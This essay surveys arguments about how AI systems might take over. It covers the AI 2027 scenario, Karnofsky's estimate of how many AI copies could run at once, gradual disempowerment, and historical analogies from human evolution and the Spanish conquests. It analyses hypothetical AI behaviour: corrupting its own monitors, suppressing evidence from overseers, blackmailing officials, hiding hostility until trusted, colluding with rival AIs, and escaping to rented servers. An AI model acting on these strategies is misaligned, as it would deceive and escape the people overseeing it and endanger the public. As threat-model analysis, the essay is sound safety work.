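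An AI that rules through a human dictator may find it harder to keep him loyal than to help him take power. The German conservatives who helped Hitler become chancellor in 1933 expected to control him, but failed. An AI could keep control by threatening to reveal the dictator's secrets, or by making itself indispensable to his surveillance system. But a dictator with a secret police could also seize the data centre the AI runs on.

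The friend's main objection was that societies adapt. A computer can be fine one minute and hacked the next, whereas people notice strange events and push back. But people adapt by learning from examples. They learned to distrust emails from unknown princes because so many of them received one. If an AI uses an approach once, on one minister, nobody else can learn from it, so adaptation protects the public better than it protects a few leaders. Competition might help both groups. One commenter on the essay expects that if AI makes persuasion easy for everyone, more people will compete for power and power will be more evenly spread. Another doubts this because a small group may own the best machines.

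According to the essay, the heads of AI companies would be the first targets, since they expect AI to turn out well and are likely to think well of anything they helped build. An AI that controlled such a company could hide spyware in the code the company's models write for customers and reach almost a billion people through its chat service.

The author's evidence that people are open to this kind of influence is "AI psychosis", a loose term for cases in which conversations with a chatbot feed a person's delusions. Some of those affected have wrecked their lives serving a chatbot's persona. The author concedes that they are probably more mentally ill than average, and they seldom control anything an AI would need. A commenter also notes that the people who fall in love with chatbots are mostly not the young engineers and security experts who would be most useful to one.

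Another commenter doubts that superhuman persuasion will come soon, because evolution has selected people for persuading one another but not for mathematics. Bensinger used the same reasoning to argue that AI would quickly overtake human scientists. If this reasoning is right, an AI's engineering would become superhuman well before its social skill. But the commenter is unsure, because language models can already write good legal arguments.

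### The social steps in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story about the next few years, with two endings. In the ending where AI takes over, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has built a misaligned system, Agent-4. The evidence against it leaks to the press, but a committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

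In *AI 2027*, the AI hardly has to influence this vote, because a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind and the people deciding would lose a lot of their own power if they slowed down. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's, and most of the persuasion comes after that.

| Date in the story | Target | What Agent-5 does | What it gains |
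|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | The oversight committee | Suppresses alarming evidence and supplies reassuring evidence | More autonomy |
| December 2027 | Members of Congress, cabinet officials, military leaders | Gives excellent advice, trades favours, perhaps blackmails an official | A trusted place in government |
| 2028 | The public | Provides popular products and softens the effects of job losses | Little opposition |
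| 2028 | US military leaders | Convinces them that China is building terrifying new weapons | Military systems without human control, and special zones for robot factories |
| 2029 | The US and Chinese governments | Proposes a peace deal together with China's AI | A joint successor that serves the two AIs' goals |

The public matters little until late in the story. In November 2027, China offers major concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President there is no reason to stop while they are winning, and he agrees.

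The last stage of the takeover depends on technology. Agent-5 instructs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build the first new factories, and by the end of 2028 the factories produce a million robots a month. Once the AI has enough robots, it no longer needs human workers. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025), a summary of the story, it then releases a biological weapon and kills everyone.

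Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming that an AI can talk anyone into anything. They say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is believable for the early steps. The committee already wants to continue, and Agent-5 has corrupted the systems that are supposed to monitor it, so it chooses what evidence the committee sees. That advantage comes from technical skill and its position inside the company, and a lobbyist with the same control over a client's information would also do very well.

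The later steps are harder to believe if Agent-5 has only the social skill of a typical lobbyist. It would be astonishing if a lobbyist got two rival militaries to give up human control of weapons, and then got both governments to replace their most valuable machines with a jointly designed AI. Agent-5 succeeds partly because its advice is better than anyone else's and partly because it has made the economy boom, so its social success depends a good deal on its ability in other fields.

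Agent-5 also benefits from having no American rival, because officials in Washington can't get a second opinion from an equally capable system. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a world in which two other American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain. Competing AIs might expose one another's lies, but they might also make a deal, as Agent-5 and the Chinese system do when they agree to support each other's interests against humans.

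### Ruling people whom the AI still needs

By the end of 2027 in the story, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but it holds back because people could probably still shut it down. We can call this the start-up phase, when an AI still depends on people for labour, electricity, chips or physical access. Bengio and colleagues expect this dependence to last until robots are as dexterous and as common as people.

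A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asks what an AI would do with power if it were brilliant at persuasion but still unable to run a civilisation without humans, and how its rule would differ from that of a company head who imposed a set of values and convinced everyone to live by them. Another commenter answers that the AI would persuade people it was safe, speed up the building of robots that could replace them, and then take over. Agent-5 follows much the same plan.

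That plan works only if the robots arrive while the AI still has its political position. In *AI 2027*, they take about two years. If they took twenty, an AI that had captured a government through one president would have to win over several successors, along with their generals and officials, and hide its purpose from all of them. The AI could instead stay in the start-up phase and rule through people indefinitely. It wouldn't grow old, so it could avoid the struggle over succession that often follows a dictator's death. But it would have to keep the cooperation of the people who ran its power stations, and nobody knows whether an AI could do that for decades while pursuing goals those people would reject if they understood them.

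## Could AI systems take over without being superhuman at either?

Most of the AI systems described so far have an exceptional talent, such as designing weapons or winning over politicians. Two other arguments for expecting a takeover don't require such a talent. In the first, AI systems no cleverer than people take over because there are so many of them. In the second, people give such systems one job after another because it is profitable, until they can no longer take the jobs back.

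### Hundreds of millions of workers

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one can use the same hardware to run many copies. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) estimates how many, using inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Her report uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing a human-level AI would need. If training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second, the computing power used for training could run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds. This is about 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies working for a year.

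That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky meant it as an illustration, for a human-level AI that arrives around 2036. His running cost is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using her figure without changing the training cost would reduce the number of copies to 30 million, but he points out that her central assumptions also make training more expensive, which would raise the number above his original estimate.

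*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the count to January 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second, so the whole stock could perform about 3 × 10²² operations a second. That is enough to run 300 million copies, using Karnofsky's figure for the computation each copy needs.

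The match with his answer is a coincidence, because his copies run on one developer's hardware, while these would occupy every AI chip in the world. Chips also run AI models at well below full speed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, assumes 5% to 30% of full speed, which leaves 15 to 90 million copies.

We can also update Karnofsky's estimate that running an AI that does one person's work takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations to produce one token, a word or piece of a word, and 100,000 to a million tokens to do a software task that takes a person an hour. Multiplying the low figures together, then the high ones, and dividing by 3,600 seconds gives between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for one person's output. Karnofsky's figure is near the top of that range, so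 it looks conservative, at least for the kind of work GPT-5 can do.

| Hardware | Running cost | Workers at once |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's training hardware, as imagined in 2022 | 10¹⁴ operations a second | 300 million |
| All AI chips in January 2026, at 5–30% of full speed | 10¹⁴ operations a second | 15–90 million |
| The same chips at the same speeds | GPT-5 on software tasks | 9 million to 3 billion |
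| OpenAI's chips in 2026, at 5–30% of full speed | 10¹⁴ operations a second | 1.7–10 million |
| AI chips shipped through 2027 | Frontier models | 33–171 million |

The OpenAI row uses about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The last row is an estimate dated 2 October 2026 from Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. It is based on the supply of fast memory rather than arithmetic speed, and it rises to billions of agents if the agents run on efficient open models.

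A single developer could therefore run about 10 million workers today. That is several times the 2.1 million people who work for the world's largest employer, but far fewer than the world's population. Epoch AI's own estimate for OpenAI in 2025 was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million, and it counts only tasks that AI can already do. These numbers are rising fast. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023.

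Systems of this kind might not stay at human level for long. *Counting AGIs* estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers are behind current AI progress. A few million AI systems doing this research could speed it up a great deal and build something much cleverer than themselves. The essay also gives reasons this might not happen, including an unexpected plateau at around human ability. Karnofsky's argument is meant to hold even if there is a plateau.

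### From numbers to control

People own the buildings the copies run in, however many copies there are. Karnofsky expects misaligned copies to behave well at first, since companies will then run more of them and trust them with more. But if their hostility became obvious too early, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. So the copies would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where nobody can switch them off.

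Human allies could rent servers in their own names, so the authorities would see an ordinary business. AI copies that found security holes in a company's systems could pretend to do their jobs while using the company's servers for their own plans. If armed forces already relied on AI to fly drones, the copies might hold some territory or make a deal with a government. A headquarters with enough weapons and human allies could deter an attack, as many small countries do, especially if nobody was sure how dangerous it was.

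People already do most of these things. Criminals recruit accomplices, and companies have hidden enormous frauds from their auditors. The plan requires only ordinary social skill, including for hiring people to do physical tasks. Its technical steps require very large numbers of competent hackers and engineers.

Limiting AI to a small number of copies might not remove the danger. Karnofsky, borrowing an image from Carl Shulman, compares a world with plenty of computing power for rent to dry tinder waiting for a spark. In such a world, an escaped AI could make a few copies of itself, earn money by trading and rent computing power to run more copies. An AI's earnings normally go to its owner, but an escaped AI could keep them.

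Even a hundred million extra scientists would have to wait for factories. This plan, like the robot forces discussed earlier, is therefore most plausible where AI already operates many of the robots and weapons.

### Would the copies work together?

Karnofsky's largest assumption is that the AIs coordinate against people. He states openly that this is a premise, and says little about how they would coordinate except that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

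Copies of one model should cooperate more easily than people do, because they run the same trained network and each can predict fairly well how the others will behave. In a comment on Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay about less sudden kinds of AI catastrophe, Wei Dai suggests that AIs could even merge their goals and become clones of one another. Companies run by such AIs could grow without the internal conflicts of large human organisations. Some countries might forbid such companies to merge, but others would allow it in order to compete, and could end up with a single AI running the whole economy.

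However, two copies of the same network can have different goals. If training has given each copy the goal of succeeding at its own task, a copy that trades shares gains nothing by helping a copy in a drug laboratory to rebel. A conspiracy that large would also be hard to keep secret. If one copy in a million warned its users, 300 million copies would produce 300 warnings. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents of AI misbehaviour and doubts that they would stop the world from using AI. But some of the 300 warnings would probably reach someone who took them seriously, even if other people might dismiss them as malfunctions.

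Cooperation between different companies' systems is a bigger assumption. Many people expect rival AIs to hold each other in check, as rival states do. Karnofsky answers that if AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to join forces, only their combined numbers and resources matter. But he assumes that they will join forces, which is the point in dispute.

No single developer's models currently run on most of the world's AI hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's total probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. If one developer's AI turned against people while running on a tenth of the world's AI chips, the other systems would have nine times as much hardware, and people could use them to find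 and fight it. This defence would fail if the other systems had the same flaw, which is a real possibility when developers copy one another's training methods.

Shulman describes an outcome between these extremes, in which AI systems take over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's AI assistants and robots remain under human control. The AI-controlled and human-controlled states both survive. That would be a disaster for well over a billion people, but humanity as a whole would not have lost its future to AI.

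### Why firms and states would hand over authority

The copies in Karnofsky's story have to act together at some point, but Christiano's essay explains how people could lose control to many separate systems with no common plan.

The first half of *What failure looks like* concerns goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can teach an AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, because anyone can count the reports. Teaching it to prevent crime is harder, because hiding crimes also lowers the count. Christiano expects AI to make organisations much better at whatever they can count. A police force might create a false sense of security by suppressing complaints. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they tried to use the money to change the world, their advisers would merely convince them that they had succeeded. People would fix many such problems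 at first, but the system would eventually become too complicated for them to repair.

The second half adds systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system has good reason to do its job well, since good work earns it more responsibility. Training therefore can't easily distinguish it from a system that simply wants to do the job. Many readers took "influence" to mean influence over people. Shulman complained that a Vox article had made this mistake, and Christiano agreed, saying he counted control of the military as a central example of influence.

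In Christiano's scenario, AI systems that want influence stay useful for as long as being useful gains them influence. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack strikes after people have automated so much that they could not recover from a general breakdown. A few systems fail, their failures disrupt others, and the systems that want influence no longer gain anything by behaving well. They don't need to have agreed on a plan, because the same crisis changes all their incentives at once. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order and find that it has no effect.

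*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI wanted power and every system did what its owner asked, because owners compete. A company that has a person check each decision is slower than one that doesn't. AI labor can also be much cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of a software engineer's debugging costs $50 to $100, while GPT-5 could do the same task for $1 to $10. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, with few equivalents for AI.

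Competition can produce this result without changing anyone's mind. Suppose, with invented figures, that firms run largely by AI have 10% of a market and grow by 20% a year, while the others grow by 5%. After 17 years, the AI-run firms have more than half the market, even if every manager who distrusted AI at the start still does. Kulveit and colleagues point out that expectations speed up the process. Students and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to have soon, so fewer people can do the work and firms need the AI more.

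AI systems would then gain power through markets, without anyone voting for it. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. People therefore steer much of production through what they buy with their wages. If wages shrink and AI managers choose the suppliers and investments, more of the economy will go towards supplying AI-run firms with what they need, such as electricity, land and chips. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen during a boom, with people growing richer while their share of economic decisions falls towards zero. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

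### Taxpayers and soldiers

Governments have also depended on the people they govern. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their citizens' taxes, labour and military service. A ruler who needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, and one whose soldiers come from the population can't mistreat it too badly, because the soldiers may refuse to fire or join a revolt.

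AI could remove each of these needs. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, and automated police and weapons would not refuse orders out of sympathy. The closest existing comparison is with "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income and are often less answerable to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions may survive a change in where the state's money comes from. But Norway still relies on Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army, and there has not yet been a state that needed its people for almost nothing.

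A state that no longer needs its people might still obey a human ruler. That would be a dictatorship, which is not an AI takeover as defined here, so the argument must also show that rulers would lose control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that rulers would face the same pressure as companies, since a government that insisted on understanding every decision would fall behind rivals that didn't. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. This is plausible for routine administration but less convincing for command of the army, where rulers have long accepted considerable inefficiency to protect themselves from coups.

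### Can owners and voters stop it?

Even if people lost their jobs, shareholders would still own the AI companies, courts would still enforce contracts, and governments could tax the profits and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues accept that capital ownership, redistribution or a universal basic income might keep people comfortable. But they argue that people who live on payments from the state lose the bargaining power they had as taxpayers, and the state gains power over them. Ownership is a legal claim that somebody has to enforce, and it is worth little if the owner can't tell what the company is doing.

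These replies show only that owners could lose real control of what they own. Rich people already own companies they don't understand, and they protect themselves with auditors, lawyers and the right to dismiss managers. If people had trustworthy AI auditors, ownership might work better than it does now. The outcome depends on whether those auditors are honest, so the safety of individual AI systems still matters a lot even if none of them seeks power.

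Voters could also turn against the change. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that strengthens the trend while neglecting feedback that would oppose it. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, as the Luddites did when they smashed textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812. More recently, the American screenwriters' union demanded protective rules on AI in its 2023 campaign. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier victims of automation. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths, so if one country surrendered to AI, the others would not necessarily follow.

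The historical evidence is mixed. The Luddites lost, and mechanised weaving spread. Jedlička himself expects opposition from "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and investments depend on AI and who would defend it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its profits for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. Many governments eventually taxed and restricted tobacco heavily. Many people died because of the delay, but governments were still able to act. During a similar delay over AI, the side that benefits might grow stronger each year while its opponents lost the ability to strike.

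Timing is the main difficulty. In a simplified economic model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, because people do the remaining tasks alongside productive machines, and then collapse before automation is complete. Workers in such an economy would have the least reason to protest when a strike would be most effective. Christiano adds that states which slow down would fall behind economically and militarily. This is a strong argument against one state slowing down alone, but a weaker one against states agreeing by treaty to slow down together.

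Shulman doubts that the world could stay long in the half-controlled state Christiano describes. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would lose nearly everything. Christiano described the second possibility in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. Once people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees, he said, they have no other way to get it done, and the employees could stop them from changing course. He also expected the slow stage to be short in calendar time, with a robot takeover perhaps a year or so later. If he is right, elections held every four or five years would often come too late. Jedlička's objection is much stronger if the process takes decades, as the word "gradual" suggests.

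### Breadth instead of brilliance

For the handover route, AI systems need to be good enough and cheap enough at most of the work that firms and governments pay for. A system that does an accountant's job slightly worse at a tenth of the cost may still replace the accountant. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many systems, and lists the required competence as "variable".

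In Christiano's account, companies and agencies end up manipulating customers and voters, which takes some social skill. They acquire it by trying many messages and keeping those that work, as advertisers already do, and no single system has to be exceptionally persuasive. Kulveit and colleagues also mention AI companions and propaganda, but their economic argument would work even if AI had no social skill.

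The hardest requirement for AI systems to meet is being able to do a wide enough range of jobs. If they could do every office job but no physical work, people would still run the power stations, the farms and most of the army, and grid workers could still halt the AI-run companies by going on strike. People would lose that leverage only when machines could do those jobs too, or when workers could no longer organise a strike.

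## Did humans come to dominate other species through technology or cooperation?

People don't depend on gorillas for anything, so gorillas have no bargaining power over them. Mountain gorillas survive mainly because people protect their forests. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether people would end up in a similar position if machines became much more intelligent than humans. He calls this the gorilla problem.

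Richard Ngo's "second species" argument, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), is that humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. He argues that AI systems will eventually be better than people at both, and that if these systems don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* collects several versions of the argument, including one from a 2015 talk by Nick Bostrom. He says chimpanzees never switched humanity off, even though humans are easy to choke, because humans foresee threats and plan around them. He argues that a superintelligent machine would do this much better.

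A general link between intelligence and control isn't enough to explain why humans dominate other species. As AI Impacts points out, elephants are much cleverer than moths but don't dominate them in any obvious sense. If humans became dominant through technology, the comparison with AI supports the engineering route to takeover, but if they did so through a talent for dealing with others, an AI with only technical ability might lack what mattered most.

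### Three explanations of the human advantage

One explanation is that humans use reasoning to overcome other species' defences. The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed this in 1987, and the psychologist Steven Pinker developed it in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010). Animals and plants evolve defences such as speed, shells and poisons, and the species that eat them normally have to evolve ways to get past those defences. Humans can invent a trap, or a way of cooking out a poison, within one lifetime, which is too fast for the prey to evolve a response. Pinker thinks that practical reasoning, cooperation and language evolved together because each makes the others more useful. A hunter who explains a new trap to a friend still knows how to make it, so the hunter loses little by sharing the idea and may get a favour in return.

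A second explanation is cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve over generations, beyond what one individual could invent. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argue in *The Cultural Niche* (2011) that people are not nearly clever enough to work out on their own how to live in most of the places they inhabit. In the 1840s, for example, ice trapped Sir John Franklin's expedition near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. All 129 men died in a region where Inuit families had lived for generations. Franklin's men were presumably no less intelligent than the Inuit, but they didn't know how to hunt seals through the ice or make suitable clothing.

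Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) adds that people often follow useful customs without understanding them. Some Amazonian peoples spend days scraping, washing and boiling bitter cassava, which removes cyanide. Shorter treatment removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate symptoms, but can leave enough cyanide to cause illness years later, so someone who relied on reasoning might well drop the extra steps.

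Barak and Edelman apply the same idea to science. They note that Newton's advantage over Archimedes was that he lived later and could build on more knowledge. They suggest that the gap between humans and chimpanzees in passing on knowledge may matter more than the gap in individual intelligence. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses cumulative culture as an argument against a quick takeover.

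The third explanation is social. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primates that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex (the outer part of the brain) relative to the rest of the brain. He argued that animals in big groups have to keep track of many relationships. In a related theory, called Machiavellian intelligence, individuals gain by outwitting one another. Each improvement in cunning makes more cunning necessary, so brains keep growing. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* treats this theory and cumulative culture as the two main theories that could explain such runaway growth.

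Dunbar's correlation doesn't show which came first, since big brains might make big groups possible. In 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues reported that diet, but not sociality, predicts brain size in primates.

### Apes and toddlers

The best-known experiment on this question is in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (Herrmann and colleagues, 2007). The researchers gave a long series of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children (sample sizes from Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*). The children were about two and a half and had not yet learned to read or gone to school. Some tests were about the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a tool. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what someone was trying to do.

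The children and the chimpanzees each got about two thirds of the answers right on the physical tests. On the social tests, the children got about three quarters right and the chimpanzees about a third. If humans just had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that these skills give children access to their culture's knowledge.

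Later work casts doubt on how much the tests measure. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons performed largely as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Either apes are less special than people thought, or the tests miss much of what distinguishes one clever animal from another. In the second case, the tie between children and chimpanzees on the physical tests could hide a real difference.

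The social comparison was also somewhat unfair to the apes, because the experimenters were human and only the children were reading a member of their own species. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees look towards the place where somebody wrongly believes an object is hidden, so they seem to have some grasp of what others think. The children's lead is probably too large for these problems to explain all of it, but we can't learn much from its exact size.

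A study of orangutans suggests that social life and technical skill are hard to separate. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems et al., 2016) compared zoo animals from two species, the Sumatran, which is sociable in the wild, and the Bornean, which is more solitary. The Sumatran orangutans were better at solving problems, although both species lived in similar zoo conditions. Animals with more chances to learn from others may also evolve to be better at learning on their own.

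None of these experiments tested persuasion. The children stood out mostly for their ability to learn from and understand people, which is very different from the ability to persuade a government to hand over its army.

### What made human brains grow?

The human brain has tripled in size since the australopithecines, the ape-like relatives of early humans. It uses a lot of energy, and because it grows first, children's bodies stay small and vulnerable for longer (McElreath 2018, *Sizing up human brain evolution*). A larger brain must therefore have brought some large benefit. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner 2018) uses a mathematical model, instead of correlations between species, to try to identify that benefit.

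In the model, a female divides her energy among growing her brain, growing the rest of her body and reproducing. Her brain uses energy to learn and remember skills, which she uses to overcome four kinds of challenge and obtain more energy. González-Forero and Gardner chose a mix of challenges, calculated the brain and body that evolution would produce, and compared them with the real ones. They repeated this across the range of possible mixes.

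| Challenge | Who competes | Share in the best fit for modern humans |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological | One person against nature | 60% |
| Cooperative | Two people together against nature | 30% |
| Between groups | Two people against two others | 10% |
| Between individuals | One person against another | 0% |

With this mix of challenges, the model produces an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, close to the real figure of about 1.31. The percentages are shares of the challenges people faced, although The Scientist's *What Made Human Brains So Big* describes the 60% as a share of the increase in brain size. In the model, ecological challenges account for the growth, and cooperation makes brains smaller, because someone who can rely on a partner's skills has less need to develop her own. Competition between individuals never produced a human-sized brain in a human-sized body, and it sometimes made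 food so hard to get that growing a brain wasn't worthwhile.

If this is right, finding and processing food did more than social intrigue to give humans large brains. But the psychologist David Geary, quoted by The Scientist, called the conclusion "likely premature" and questioned whether the model captured how demanding life in a group is. The model treats cooperation as two people of the same age pooling their skills, which leaves out most of what makes dealing with people difficult, such as working out whom to trust. González-Forero and Gardner themselves call the analysis an illustrative starting point.

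They also found that a human-sized brain evolved only if young people kept gaining a good deal from each new skill as they learned more. They suggest that culture made this possible, because a child who can learn from the whole group doesn't run out of useful things to learn. So the "ecological" answer may depend on cumulative culture. In González-Forero's revised 2024 model, selection doesn't favour large brains directly. Brain size increases because it is genetically linked to a trait involved in fertility, and this link arises when people face a difficult environment and, apparently, have cumulative culture.

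Brain size doesn't determine which species dominates. Neanderthals went extinct even though their brains were larger than ours, at 1.44 kilograms in the data that González-Forero and Gardner used.

### Animals did not have to agree

How humans cooperated with one another is a separate matter from how they overcame other animals. Hunters needed to plan together, share meat and teach the young to make spears, but they didn't need any social skill with the mammoth itself, beyond some idea of where it would run.

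Most of the world's largest land mammals disappeared between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. In a 2006 review, Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky counted the genera (groups of related species) of mammals over 44 kilograms that died out. Australia lost 88% of them, South America 83% and North America 72%, compared with 36% in northern Eurasia and 18% in Africa. This pattern fits quite well with human hunting as the cause, because African animals had evolved alongside humans, while those in Australia and the Americas met skilled hunters for the first time.

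Climate is the main rival explanation. People arrived in North America roughly as the last ice age was ending, so the two causes are hard to separate, and researchers still disagree about how much each contributed. But similar animals had survived earlier warm periods, and the Australian losses came tens of thousands of years before the ice age ended. Climate explains little of a more recent extinction, that of Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee that weighed several tonnes. Europeans first described it in 1741, and hunters had killed off the last known population by about 1768.

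Ice age hunters had spears and fire, and probably did not plan to exterminate anything. Large mammals breed slowly, so a small extra loss each year is enough to wipe them out eventually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a population of a million animals could grow by 3% a year without hunting, and that hunters kill 5% a year. The population shrinks by about 2% a year, and after 500 years only about 40 animals are left, though no single generation of hunters would have seen much change.

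Habitat loss requires even less contact. A farmer who clears forest for crops can deprive gorillas of their home without ever seeing a gorilla. This is probably the most useful part of the analogy to AI, because it shows how one species can ruin another through many ordinary economic decisions, without hostility or communication. An AI-run economy that took over land and energy for its own purposes would affect people in much the same way.

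Domestication is closer to a social route to dominance. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large plant-eating mammals that people might have domesticated, of which they domesticated only 14 before modern times. He argued that most of the 14 were easier to domesticate because they lived in herds with a clear order of rank, so a human could take over as leader. Sheep follow a shepherd because they already follow other sheep. Cheetahs, by contrast, seldom breed in captivity, so people who wanted tame ones had to keep catching them in the wild.

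Livestock now outweigh all wild mammals by more than ten to one, but farmers decide where the animals live, when they breed and when they die. An AI that controlled people through their habits of trust and loyalty could likewise leave them numerous and well fed but with no say in their future, and most of them might never notice a moment of defeat.

Relations between species also take milder forms. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points to mutualism, in which both species benefit, as one possible model for people and AI. In parts of Africa, for example, a bird called the honeyguide leads people to wild bees' nests and eats the wax they leave behind. This arrangement works because each side can do something the other can't. For a similar arrangement with AI to last, people would need to keep some ability that AI lacks.

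### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Gorillas can't form alliances with people or study their weapons, but human societies can do both when they meet a stronger power. Conquest among humans is therefore a better test of whether a small group with some technical advantage also needs social skill. Before *AI 2027*, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote an essay about three such conquests in the early 1500s.

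Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and set out to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him for a while. The Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited the survivors. An uprising then drove him out of the capital, Tenochtitlán, with heavy losses. When he returned in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that took the city.

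Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and just as a civil war was ending. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, ambushed him at their meeting and gave orders through him for months. The Spanish then ruled through puppet emperors.

The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. Between 1506 and 1513, he captured many of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies who had more cannon than he did. (The plan never fully succeeded, since his attack on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, failed in 1513.)

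Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region with technology and cunning that are only somewhat better than its opponents'. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, so he thinks the Spaniards must also have had better strategy and diplomacy. He attributes this advantage to experience, since the Spanish and Portuguese had already conquered several foreign peoples, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with Europeans.

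In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes military takeover as largely a diplomatic process. Each victory attracts allies who help win the next one, so a conqueror never has to be stronger than everybody else at once. An AI might do the same without nanotechnology, by advising one human faction until the AI became the real ruler.

Historians give the local allies a larger part. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasises disease and the divisions among native peoples, many of whom wanted help against their strongest neighbour. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, had been fighting the Aztecs for decades, so they had good reasons to join him that didn't depend on his charm, and it's not obvious who was using whom. The Spanish later broke treaties with their allies, although Tlaxcala kept a favoured status. For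 years after the conquest, the Spanish relied on local rulers and existing tribute systems, partly because few Spaniards spoke the languages.

Weapons helped the Spaniards, but guns and metal armour mattered less than people often imagine. The guns could take two minutes to reload, and many soldiers gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Restall thinks the steel sword was their most effective weapon. Horses also helped a great deal, because Inca and Aztec infantry had never faced a cavalry charge.

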